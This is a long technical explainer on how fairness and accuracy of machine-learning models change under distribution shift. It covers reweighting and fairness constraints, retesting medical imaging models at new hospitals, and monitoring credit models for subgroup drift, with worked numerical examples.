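The MC-Pseudolabel algorithm starts from an ordinary model. Among records with the same score, it checks whether the environment a record probably came from helps predict the outcome. It uses the resulting predictions as new training labels, retrains the model, and repeats this until the errors stop improving. If nobody has labelled the environments, it gives more weight to records that a preliminary model predicted badly.

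The table compares it with ordinary training and other robustness methods, all tuned without data from the test environment. The last column is for a model trained on data from the test environment.

| Task and measure | Ordinary training | Best other robustness method | MC-Pseudolabel | Trained on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in new occupations, error | 0.487 | 0.455 | 0.428 | 0.332 |
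| Ships' power use, error | 1.92 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.18 |
| Poverty from satellite images, correlation in the worse of urban and rural areas | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

MC-Pseudolabel's clearest result was on the income task, where it closed 38% of the gap between ordinary training and training on the new occupations. The next best method, CLOvE, also works by improving calibration. On the other two tasks, the differences between MC-Pseudolabel and the best competitor were smaller than the reported standard errors. Across settings on the ship data, MC-Pseudolabel's errors on familiar data closely tracked its errors on shifted data, which makes it easier to choose a good model before outcomes from a new population are available.

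### Requiring equal error rates

Developers can also require equal losses across groups during training. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) works out when this improves average performance in a population whose group proportions differ from those in the training data.

Suppose ordinary training gives a loss of L₁ for the majority and a higher loss of L₀ for the minority, while a model trained under the constraint has a loss of c for both. If the majority makes up a share p of the new population, the ordinary model's average loss is pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀. The constrained model's average loss is c for every mixture. The constraint therefore helps when

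p < (L₀ − c) / (L₀ − L₁).

The earlier lender's model had error rates of 8% for the majority and 24% for the minority. If a constrained model has an error rate of 14% for both, the threshold majority share is (24 − 14) / (24 − 8) = 62.5%. At the original majority share of 95%, the constraint raises the average error from 8.8% to 14%, but in a market with equal-sized groups, it lowers the error from 16% to 14%. If the lender had equalized the rates by raising the majority's error to 24%, the threshold would be zero and the constraint would never help.

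Maity and colleagues also identify cases in which the constraint recovers the best possible model for the new population. The main condition is that this model has equal losses across groups. A model with equal losses across groups has the same average loss whatever the mix of groups, so the equal-loss model that performs best on the training data is also the best equal-loss model for the new population. This holds however rare the minority was in training, as long as the data within each group stay the same.

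The argument for equalized odds is similar, but equalized odds compares people with the same outcome. Group proportions among defaulters and among repayers can change freely as long as the overall default rate stays the same. Leaving half of one group's repayers out of a dataset raises the overall default rate, so the constraint may fail to recover the best model.

The main condition often fails. In the example with two risk bands, even the best possible model had error rates of 16% and 31%, so requiring equal rates would move the lender away from the best model for any mixture. The theory also does not cover sufficiency, because it compares people with the same true outcome rather than people with the same score.

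Maity and colleagues tested an equalized-odds constraint on COMPAS, a set of US criminal justice records used to predict reoffending, and on census income data. They trained models on the original mixture of groups, then tested them on that mixture and on one with equal group sizes and the same outcome rate.

| Test population | Accuracy without constraint | Accuracy with constraint |
|---|---|---|
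| COMPAS, original mixture | 66.8% | 66.0% |
| COMPAS, equal groups | 63.4% | 65.2% |
| Census incomes, original mixture | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| Census incomes, equal groups | 84.8% | 85.2% |

The constraint reduced accuracy on the original mixture and increased it with equal groups, which fits the theory. The differences on census incomes are only about as large as the variation between random splits of the data.

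A simulation showed a larger effect. When the minority made up 2% of the training data but half of the test data, the unconstrained model misclassified every minority member who had one of the two outcomes, so its accuracy was near 75%. The constrained model's accuracy hardly changed with the minority's share of the training data.

### Measuring the price of fairness

Maity and colleagues compared the constrained model with one trained on the wrong mixture for the new population. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* argues that such comparisons can make fairness constraints look better than they are. It defines the price of fairness as the lowest loss any fair model can reach in the new population, minus the lowest loss any model can reach. This price can't be negative, because the fair models are a subset of all the models. If a constraint appears to improve accuracy, the unconstrained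 model must not have been the best available, for instance because training gave the minority too little weight.

The paper therefore recommends correcting the group proportions before measuring the price. Weighting the records to match the new population exactly is not always best, because a few records from a rare group then have a large influence. With 9,500 records from one group and 500 from another, giving the groups equal weight reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 to 1,900. The paper proposes a compromise:

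weight on the minority = (1 − γ) × its share in the new population + γ × its share in the training data.

If these shares are 50% and 5% and γ is 0.3, the minority gets 36.5% of the weight. The developer can choose γ by testing several values on held-out records. A larger γ is better when the minority sample is small or when one model suits both groups.

In the paper's main demonstration, women made up 5% of the 1,000 census records used for training and half of the test population. A model trained with a demographic parity constraint was 76.2% accurate, which was 1.4 points better than ordinary training (74.8%) but 1.3 points worse than reweighting without the constraint (77.5%).

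This demonstration is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper. That experiment should be harder, because women made up 1% of its 1,000 training records, yet ordinary training reached 82.3% and reweighting 82.4%. Against a baseline of 82.3%, the constrained model would not have appeared to help at all. In the paper's larger census experiment, the model with demographic parity scored about 4.6 points lower than the reweighted model. The argument for a corrected baseline is sound, but these results do not show how often an uncorrected baseline reverses the conclusion.

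The paper also warns against using a measured loss of accuracy to argue that fairness is not worthwhile. A lender may accept lower accuracy to treat groups more equally, and the corrected comparison only estimates how much accuracy the lender gives up.

Reweighting requires an estimate of the new population's group proportions, while the constraint that Maity and colleagues study does not. A lender that knows the mix of applicants in a new market should try reweighting first. If it cannot predict the mix, it can compare the constrained model with Group DRO, which doesn't need that estimate either.

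## Retesting a medical model at another hospital

A fairness guarantee usually depends on something staying the same, such as the data within each group. When a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere, its patients, scanners and diagnostic habits may differ from those behind the training data. The hospital can test the model by running it on past cases and comparing the predictions with the recorded diagnoses, which researchers call external validation.

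Few studies combine external validation with a fairness test. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which 27 (35%) tested their model on data from another centre. Accuracy was a median of 6.4 percentage points lower there. Only 11 studies (14%) compared accuracy between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five percentage points. None of the 78 studies set a maximum acceptable gap in advance.

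### What to report for each group

As in any test of groups, the hospital should choose in advance which groups to compare and which errors to measure. It should keep the model and its cut-off fixed, then report each group's miss rate and false-alarm rate, with the number of patients behind each figure. The same figures from the training hospital should appear alongside for comparison. The hospital should also check calibration, for example whether 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the disease.

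AUC alone can hide a serious failure because it does not depend on the cut-off. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies of models for CT and MRI scans and found a median AUC drop of only about 0.03 at new sites. Yet one model for detecting neck fractures correctly cleared 94% of patients without a fracture in its original test and only 70% in a group of older trauma patients. It detected about the same share of fractures in both (85% and 86%).

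A hospital group should report each site separately, because pooled results can mix differences between patients with differences between hospitals. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from two American hospitals. All the Hispanic patients came from Boston, and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford. In the pooled data, the racial groups with the highest and lowest false-alarm rates differed by a median of 21 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease. The median difference was 12 in Boston alone and 6 at Stanford alone.

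A hospital retesting a model should compare its results by equipment as well as by patient group. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) compared a brain-scan model's AUC by age, sex, race and scanner manufacturer. The main gaps were between manufacturers and appeared on two types of MRI scan. Most of the model's early training data came from Siemens scanners. A hospital that uses another manufacturer's scanners could therefore get worse results for all its patients, even if the original fairness report showed no gap by race or sex.

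### Accuracy and fairness in six chest X-ray datasets

The most detailed study of how fairness changes between hospitals is *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It used six public datasets, which differ greatly in how common each finding is.

| Dataset | Location | Images | Labelled "No Finding" | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
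| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 3.4% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 4.7% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | No data | 28.4% |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | 0.3% |
| VinDr-CXR | Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2% | 0.7% |

They trained 3,456 models on the Boston data, one for each combination of four tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starts. The four tasks were detecting a collapsed lung, detecting fluid around the lungs, detecting an enlarged heart, and recognizing X-rays with no abnormal finding. The groupings were by age, by race, by sex, and by race and sex together.

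For each task, Yang and colleagues chose the error that would leave an ill patient untreated. For the three diseases, this is a false negative, or missed case. For "No Finding", it is a false positive, which means the model labeled an ill patient healthy. They compared the rate of this error between two groups at a time, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups in Boston. Group DRO and DANN, which removes group information from a model's representation, could close much of the gap with little loss of AUC. A developer with only the Boston data might have concluded that these methods had solved the problem.

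The researchers then tested the models on the other five datasets. In every combination of task and grouping, models with a high AUC in Boston also tended to have a high AUC elsewhere. Fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations, the gap in Boston was negatively correlated with the gap elsewhere, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair in the new data. Another three had a weak positive correlation, below 0.5. The correlations ranged from −0.50, for a collapsed lung by race and sex, to 0.98, for fluid around the lungs by age.

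In the remaining eight combinations, fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere at least moderately well. But even a correlation of 0.98 only means that the models rank in nearly the same order of fairness at both hospitals. If every model's gap doubled at the new hospital, the correlation would be perfect even though the worse-served group faced a larger gap.

Yang and colleagues merged the five outside datasets into one, so a gap between age groups or sexes could partly reflect differences between hospitals. The comparisons by race avoid this problem because only one of the five datasets, Stanford's, recorded race.

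### How a gap grows at a new hospital

To explain a new gap, Yang and colleagues split it into the old gap and the difference in how far each group's error rate moved. For groups 1 and 2,

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate).

The equation always holds because a group's new error rate is its old rate plus the change. A model with no gap between two groups at one hospital will therefore have one at the next unless the move changes both groups' error rates by the same amount.

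One example is a "No Finding" model trained at Stanford and tested in Boston. The share of ill patients the model classified as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men. The two rates had been almost equal at Stanford, but in Boston the women's rate was 3.2 points higher.

These figures add up if the women's rate was already 0.1 points higher at Stanford, since 0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2. The paper gives the Stanford gap as −0.1, which would make the new gap 3.0, so the two groups were probably subtracted in the opposite order there. Either way, nearly all of the gap appeared when the model was moved to the new hospital. Correcting the model at Stanford could not have removed it, because the gap there was only 0.1 points.

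Some of the change between hospitals may come from the cut-off. Yang and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each dataset to maximize a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. With a cut-off chosen this way, a model tends to classify more patients as healthy where healthy patients are common, and the share labelled "No Finding" was 10% at Stanford and 40% in Boston. A hospital that repeats the test should therefore report the error rates at the original cut-off and at any new one.

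Retesting also requires many patients. The change in the gap depends on four error rates, each estimated from a sample. If each rate has a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the change is √(4 × 2²) = 4 points. A tester would need about 5,200 ill patients of each sex at each hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.1-point change when error rates are near 20%.

### Choosing a model for an untested hospital

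A developer who cannot get data from the new hospital still has to choose one of many trained models. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for this choice that used only data from the training hospital. They first discarded models whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. They then used each rule to pick one of the remaining models and measured that model's fairness gap in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping. Their benchmark was the model with the smallest gap in the new data, which a developer could not have identified in advance.

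Models that encoded the least demographic information had smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the training hospital. To measure this information, the researchers froze each model's representation and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from it. Lower accuracy meant that the representation contained less information about the group. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap in the new data.

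This fits the theorem by Jones and colleagues that removing group information can help only when the training and deployment data differ. But removing it can also discard useful evidence. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where sex directly affects the risk.

The evidence for the rule is weaker than its p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. A rank test on 42 settings cannot produce a p-value that small. The test must have treated the 1,000 random resamples as separate observations, and a researcher can create as many resamples as they like. The test also compares gaps between groups, so a model could come out ahead by performing worse on the better-served group.

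Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2023), in *MEDFAIR*, found no such advantage for fairness methods. They compared ordinary training with ten alternatives on ten sets of medical images. They tested on new data using two pairs of datasets, one of chest X-rays and one of brain MRI scans. No method was significantly better than ordinary training on either the original or the new data. Some methods that ranked above ordinary training on the original data ranked below it on the new data.

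Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a cut-off, while MEDFAIR mainly measured overall AUC, the worst group's AUC and the AUC gap. With only two pairs of datasets, MEDFAIR also had little chance of finding a modest benefit at new sites. Its results are a reason to doubt that any fairness method helps reliably, but they do not rule out the benefit that Yang and colleagues found for DANN.

The choice among ordinary models did matter in *MEDFAIR*. One rule was to keep only the models that no other model could beat for one group without doing worse for another, then pick the one with the highest worst-group AUC. Compared with picking the model with the highest overall AUC, this significantly improved the worst group's result without significantly lowering the overall one. The comparison used data from the training source, so a developer can apply the rule without outside data but still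 has to test the chosen model elsewhere.

### The cost to calibration

Models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration. For the "No Finding" task, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 between the two gaps when they grouped patients by age. The correlation was −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race, and −0.45 for race and sex together. Models with smaller gaps in error rates also tended to have lower average precision, a measure of how many of the patients a model flags have the condition.

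The conflict between separation and sufficiency explains why this happens. The study's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), reports that 64% of the Boston X-rays of patients aged 18 to 40 had the label "No Finding", compared with 23% for those aged 80 to 100. Suppose a model gives an all-clear to 80% of healthy patients and 20% of ill patients in both age groups. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but an all-clear is right for 88% of the younger patients who get one and only 54% of the older ones. A doctor who trusts the all-clear equally for both groups will send home many older patients who are ill.

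A hospital therefore has to decide how doctors will use the output before choosing a criterion. If they read the score as a risk, calibration in each group matters most. If the output determines which X-rays a radiologist sees first, the share of ill patients the model misses in each group may matter more.

### Testing what changed between sites

A tester can see from error rates that fairness has changed, but not why. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, developed tests to find which parts of the data differ between two sites. The tester starts with a diagram of what causes what. In their skin-disease example, age and sex affect which condition a person has, and all three affect the photograph. For each variable, the tester weights the patients so that the variable's causes have the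 same distribution at both sites, then checks whether the variable itself differs.

The tester weights the data as in a weighted evaluation, but compares the hospitals' data instead of a model's errors. If a disease is still more common at one hospital after weighting by age, the age mix cannot explain the whole difference.

Schrouff and colleagues applied the tests to a model that suggests diagnoses from photographs of skin. They trained it on 12,024 cases from clinics in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the American data and 12.86 points on the Colombian data.

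The Colombian and American data differed in their patients, diagnoses and photographs. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Among people of the same age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed significantly in frequency. The photographs differed even among similar patients with the same condition. For example, older women with one common benign growth had a median of three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data.

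The table shows why this matters for fairness. The first row follows from the definition of subpopulation shift, and the other rows list conditions that Schrouff and colleagues collected from earlier work.

| What is the same at both sites | What carries over |
|---|---|
| The inputs and outcomes within each group | Every group's error rates, and so every gap |
| The inputs of people with the same group and outcome | The equalized-odds gap |
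| The inputs of people in the same group | The demographic-parity gap |
| The risk that given inputs carry | The chance of an error for someone with those inputs |

None of these conditions held for the skin-disease model, and standard remedies rely on at least one of them. For instance, one method keeps only the inputs that meet the condition for the chosen fairness measure, which may leave no usable inputs when several parts of the data change at once.

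In a second example, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 17,641 patients in general intensive care to predict who would stay more than three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units of the same hospital system. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the model was less accurate for people aged 45 to 64 than for others in general care and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. A remedy that favored this age group because of the general-care results could therefore backfire in the cardiac units.

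The researchers adjusted the predictions to equalize error rates across age groups in general care. The accuracy gap between age groups there fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, that gap grew to 11.4 points and the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16, because the adjustment had corrected for a pattern that did not exist there.

These tests need data from the new site and a correct causal diagram, and they can miss a real change when there are few patients. They are most useful for ruling out remedies whose assumptions clearly fail.

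### Foundation models for medical images

Many newer systems adapt a foundation model trained on a large collection of images. The results from 2026 suggest that these models still produce unequal error rates across groups, although their more varied training data might be expected to narrow the gaps.

Lotfinia and colleagues built their 117 chest X-ray models by pairing each of nine pretrained image models with each of 13 findings. For each model, they chose a single cut-off that detected 80% of the cases in the validation data and used it for every group at every hospital. False-alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 of the models in Boston and 54 at Stanford, but AUC did not in any model at either hospital. The pattern was the same for 299 further models, including some whose pretraining data had equal numbers from each racial category.

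This suggests an easier remedy than retraining. If a model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall, changing that group's cut-off can bring either its false-alarm rate or its detection rate in line with other groups. Lotfinia and colleagues advise developers to examine the cut-off for each group first. A hospital would have to repeat this check itself, since the typical gap in Boston was twice that at Stanford. It should also check calibration, because higher scores may correctly reflect a higher rate of disease.

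The lack of significant AUC gaps is weaker evidence than it looks. The median gap by race in Boston was 0.060, slightly above the 0.059 in the pooled data, where 40 models had significant gaps. The main change was in the gap expected from chance alone, which was 0.046 in the smaller Boston sample and 0.035 in the pooled one. For a typical model, a gap in Boston had to be about 0.08 to be significant, even before the correction for multiple tests.

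*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the advice to choose models with little demographic information. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues adapted one foundation model, Rad-DINO, in several ways and measured how strongly each version encoded race. The version that used only the model's early layers encoded race less strongly than those using later layers, but had some of the largest AUC gaps between groups. Yang and colleagues had found the opposite in Boston, where models that encoded more demographic information had larger fairness gaps.

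The difference may come from the measures. If a model adds 10 points to the risk score of every patient in one group, the group's AUC does not change, but its false-alarm rate at a shared cut-off rises. Gupta and colleagues compared only AUC, so they could not have detected this kind of shortcut. Their result is a good reason not to treat encoded race as proof of unfairness. But they tested on only one dataset, from the same source as the training data, so they did not test whether models that encode less information about race do better at new hospitals.

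Foundation models also make it harder to find a hospital whose images the model has not already seen. Lotfinia and colleagues checked the published list of images used to pretrain Rad-DINO and found 114,625 of their 125,992 chest X-ray test images on it. The pretraining did not use the diagnoses, but the model had still learned from images of those hospitals' patients, taken on their scanners. A tester should ask for the list of pretraining data and, where possible, use images that have never been public.

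### Validation and retraining in the opioid study

In a fuller external validation, *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) examined a logistic regression model that predicts which surgical patients will still be receiving opioids three to six months later. The researchers tested the model at Stanford, where it had been trained, and on 397,150 patients of the Veterans Health Administration, then retrained it on the veterans' records.

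The outcome was more than twice as common among the veterans (34.3%) as at Stanford (14.7%). AUC fell from 0.74 at Stanford to 0.70 for the veterans, and some differences between groups became significant. AUC was 0.68 for Hispanic veterans and 0.70 for others. It was 0.63 for patients who had received opioids before surgery and 0.68 for those who had not.

Some of these differences may have existed at Stanford but gone undetected. The Stanford test had only 8,301 patients, about one for every 48 veterans, so its intervals were much wider. Before concluding that the move caused a gap, a tester should compare the gap's size at both sites, as well as its statistical significance.

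The overall AUC of 0.70 was also higher than the AUC for either opioid group, because it includes pairs of patients from different groups, and earlier opioid use alone helps to rank those pairs. The overall AUC therefore overstates how much the model would help a doctor choose among patients who have all used opioids before.

The researchers also estimated how useful the model would be for decisions. If a doctor would intervene at a predicted risk of t or more, the net benefit per patient is

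[true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)] / number of patients.

At t = 20%, each false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive. The model is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of both treating everyone and treating no one.

For patients who had used opioids before, the risk threshold at which treating everyone had no net benefit rose from about 20% at Stanford to about 50% among the veterans, because the outcome was more common among the veterans. With an outcome rate of p and a threshold of t, treating everyone has a net benefit of p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which is zero when t = p. Naderalvojoud and colleagues present the change as a disparity in the model's usefulness, but it would have been the same for any model. Calibration was the clearer sign of a problem, since the model underestimated this group's risk when it predicted less than 60%.

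Retraining on the veterans' own records raised AUC from 0.70 to 0.82, and performance improved for most groups. The gap between patients with and without earlier opioid use remained. The new model was trained on about nine times as many records as the old one, so part of the gain may come from the amount of data rather than its source. Still, the gain was far larger than those from most fairness and robustness methods, so a hospital with enough records should try retraining early.

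### What a fairness result from one hospital supports

A fairness result from one hospital applies to one model at one cut-off, for the groups, errors and kinds of patient tested. It also applies at another hospital that differs only in the proportions of those groups, because each group's error rates stay the same. If a disease is more common at the second hospital but looks the same on X-rays within each group, equal miss and false-alarm rates also carry over, although calibration may not. Someone has to show that one of these conditions holds, and neither held in the examples that Schrouff and colleagues studied.

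The result does not support a general label such as "fair model", and a hospital should not accept one from a supplier in place of its own test. Haoran Zhang, who co-led the chest X-ray study, similarly advises hospitals in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* to evaluate outside models on their own data and to train their own models when they have enough data. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation, so the hospital may be the first to test the model outside its original setting.

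A gap between groups at the training hospital still needs fixing, because it harms patients there whether or not the fix works elsewhere. The developer should give a new hospital each group's error rates and sample sizes, not just the gap, so that the hospital can calculate which group's results have changed.

Many hospitals will have too few patients from a rare group to retest the model on that group. Such a hospital can run the model in the background without showing doctors its predictions, and pool its results with those of similar hospitals while still reporting each hospital separately. Until it has enough cases, it should list the model's performance for that group as unmeasured.

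## Monitoring a credit model when outcomes arrive late

A lender has to wait to check this year's decisions, because borrowers may default months or years after receiving a loan. It also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. According to *Hidden Tails* (2026), the online lender Lending Club received 390,644 applications in 2012 and refused 337,277 of them. Even after every loan had ended, the company knew the repayment outcomes for only 14% of applicants.

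### What a lender can see, and when

| Time since the decision | What the lender can compare between groups | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Inputs, missing fields, scores and approval rates | Changes in who applies or in what their files contain |
| A few months | Missed payments on new loans | Early signs that a score carries a different risk than before |
| One to several years | Defaults | Calibration and error rates among approved applicants |
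| No limit | Repayment by refused applicants, if someone lends to them | Error rates among all applicants |

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) contrasts credit with card fraud, where outcomes arrive within 30 to 180 days.

Early default figures can mislead because bad loans often end sooner than good ones. Suppose 18 months after a lender makes 1,000 three-year loans, 100 borrowers have defaulted, 200 have repaid early and 700 are still paying. The default rate among finished loans is 33%, although most of the other 700 borrowers will probably repay. The lender should compare loans at the same age, for example by comparing the share of this year's borrowers who default within 18 months with the same share for last year's.

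Some tools estimate a model's error rate before any outcomes arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes one that treats each score as the true risk. If the model predicts repayment for 100 people who each have a score of 10%, the tool estimates 10 mistakes. If a recession doubles these people's risk without changing their files, the estimate is still 10. The tool therefore cannot detect an outcome shift, which may be the lender's biggest worry.

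### Detecting a shift confined to one group

Lenders commonly compare old and new scores with the population stability index:

PSI = sum over score bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

The usual alarm threshold for the population stability index is 0.2. Suppose a group makes up 5% of applicants, and the share of its members with a high-risk score rises from 50% to 80%, while the share among everyone else stays at 20%. The index is 0.42 for the group but only 0.001 for all applicants together, so a lender that monitors only the overall index will miss the shift.

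The 0.2 alarm is also unreliable for small groups. With ten score bands and 100 people in each period, the index averages about 0.18 by chance even when nothing has changed, and the alarm goes off about a third of the time. A test that accounts for sample size is safer.

Tests that use outcomes can also miss a change in a small group. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) trained models on artificial loan records and then gradually changed the relation between inputs and outcome in one subgroup. In their example, the subgroup made up 2% of the records, and accuracy fell to zero within it but by only about 2% overall. Four common drift detectors worked almost perfectly when the subgroup made up at least about 10% of the data. None worked well for much smaller subgroups, where they missed changes rather than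 raising false alarms.

The obvious remedy is to test each group separately. Giobergia, de Alfaro and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, compare a group's accuracy in a reference period with its accuracy now, then divide the difference by its uncertainty:

t = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(v₁ + v₂).

Here μ is the estimated accuracy in each period and v is its variance. The estimate is μ = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2), where a is the number of correct predictions and b is the number of wrong ones. This formula pulls estimates from small samples towards 50%. Suppose a model was right about 340 of 400 group members last year and 70 of 100 this year. Then t is 3.1, which is strong evidence of a change. If the model had instead been right about 14 of 20 this year, its observed accuracy would still be 70%, but t would be only 1.7, so the drop could easily be chance.

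Their software chooses subgroups automatically but leaves out those below a minimum share of the training data. A lender would have to add its rare groups by hand.

Frequent testing also creates false alarms. A lender that tests 20 groups every month at the 5% level should expect about 12 false alarms a year if nothing has changed. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) gives two kinds of error bound for fairness measures that a lender updates after every decision. A pointwise bound holds with the stated confidence at any one check, while a uniform bound is wider but holds with that confidence across all checks together, so the lender can check as often as it likes.

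A cumulative sum (CUSUM) helps detect small, lasting changes. Each month the lender subtracts the allowed fairness gap from the actual gap and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero if it becomes negative. If the allowed gap is 5 points and the actual gap stays at 7, the total reaches an alarm limit of 6 after three months. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) recommends such monitoring whenever a developer adjusts a finished model's decisions to make them fairer, although the recommendation still needs testing on a model in use.

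### How much data a drift test needs

The best evidence on sample sizes comes from medicine. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated shifts in 130,486 images of the retina. Their model, trained to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes, found between 50% and 79% of serious cases, depending on the ethnic group. A change in the mix of patients could therefore change its overall performance.

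The most successful test trained a classifier to tell old images from new ones. It doesn't need diagnoses, so a hospital can run it right away. The table shows how many images of each kind were used to train the classifier, and the test then used up to 500 more of each.

| Change in the new images | Training images of each kind | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quality too poor to appear in the old data | 100 | 100% |
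| Only patients with other illnesses | 500 | 100% |
| Only Asian patients, or only patients of African descent | 500 | 100% |
| Only Latin American patients, the largest group in the old data | 2,000 | Nearly 100% |
| Only one sex | 30,000 | 79% |

The shift to patients of one sex was hardest to detect because a patient's sex is not visible in these images. It was also relatively harmless, since the model found 66% of serious cases in both men and women.

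Shifts towards rare groups were easier to detect in this study, but every new image came from the rare group, so the finding doesn't necessarily contradict the results on artificial loan records. Detection became harder when Koch and colleagues made the shifts weaker. A lender whose share of recent immigrants rises from 5% to 8% faces a much harder problem, and should count immigrants directly if it can identify them.

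### One change, several fairness results

Suppose a lender's model flags likely defaulters, and the lender refuses everyone it flags. In one group, 10% of applicants would default. The model flags 80% of these people (the true positive rate) and 10% of those who would repay (the false positive rate). The share flagged is then

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 17%,

and the precision, or the share of flagged people who would default, is 0.08 / 0.17 = 47%.

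Now suppose the group's default rate rises to 20%, but defaulters' files still look like past defaulters' files, and repayers' files like past repayers' files. The true and false positive rates stay the same, so a model that satisfied separation still does. But the share flagged rises to 24% and precision rises to 67%. If another group's default rate has stayed at 10%, the two groups, which used to match on every measure, now differ by 7 points in refusal rate and 20 points in precision.

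Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that a model's equalized-odds gap stays the same when only the default rates within groups change. The demographic-parity gap generally shifts, unless the model is uninformative or the changes in the groups offset each other. In their simulation, the equalized-odds gap stayed near 3 points while the demographic-parity gap grew from almost zero to more than 20.

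They also show how to estimate the new default rate without waiting for defaults. If the error rates have not changed, it is

(share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate) = (24 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 20%.

This is useful, but the assumption carries all the weight. The table compares this case with two other changes.

| What changed | Default rate | Share flagged | Defaulters flagged | Repayers flagged | Precision |
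|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 17% | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| More people default, but files look the same given the outcome | 20% | 24% | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| A credit bureau stops recording rent, so repayers look riskier | 10% | 24% | 80% | 18% | 33% |
| Everyone's risk rises by 10 points, whatever their file | 20% | 17% | 49% | 9% | 57% |

The share flagged is 24% both when the group has become riskier and when the lender has started to refuse many more good borrowers, and the formula would give a default rate of 20% in both cases. In the last row, the share flagged does not change, although the model now misses half of the defaulters. A change in approval rates can be a reason to investigate, but the lender needs outcomes to find the cause.

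Asiaee and Aryan propose correcting scores for the estimated default rates and then setting a cut-off for each group to restore demographic parity. On simulated data, this narrowed the demographic-parity gap from 10.6 points to 2.0 but widened the equalized-odds gap from 2.9 to about 15. Changing only the cut-offs narrowed the demographic-parity gap almost as much, to 2.3 points. A lender should therefore decide which criterion it cares about before responding to an alarm. The law may also forbid using a different cut-off for each group.

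### Limits on future fairness gaps

A lender may want to know before deployment how bad a gap could become. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate this from a limit on how far each group's data can change. If only default rates change, and group g's rate moves by at most B_g, then for two groups

new demographic-parity gap ≤ old gap + sum over groups of B_g × |true positive rate − false positive rate|.

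In the example, the last term is 0.7 for each group. If each group's default rate could move by up to 5 points, the gap could grow by at most 0.7 × 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 7 points. It would grow by the full 7 points if both rates moved 5 points in opposite directions, widening the existing gap.

For covariate shift, the gap can grow by at most the sum over groups of

√(β(1 − β) × V),

where β is the share flagged and V is the variance of the density ratio, which compares how common each kind of file is in the new and old data. Suppose half of each group has a short credit history, and that share could rise to 60%. V is then 0.04, and with 17% flagged, each group adds 7.5 points. This bound is loose. Even if everyone the model flags had a short history, the share flagged would rise by only 3.4 points.

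Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with changes in US census data between 2014 and 2018 and found the bounds usable even when the assumptions held only approximately. But someone still has to supply the limits. A lender could use the largest change in each group's default rate over the past 15 years, but the guarantee would then fail in a recession worse than any in that period.

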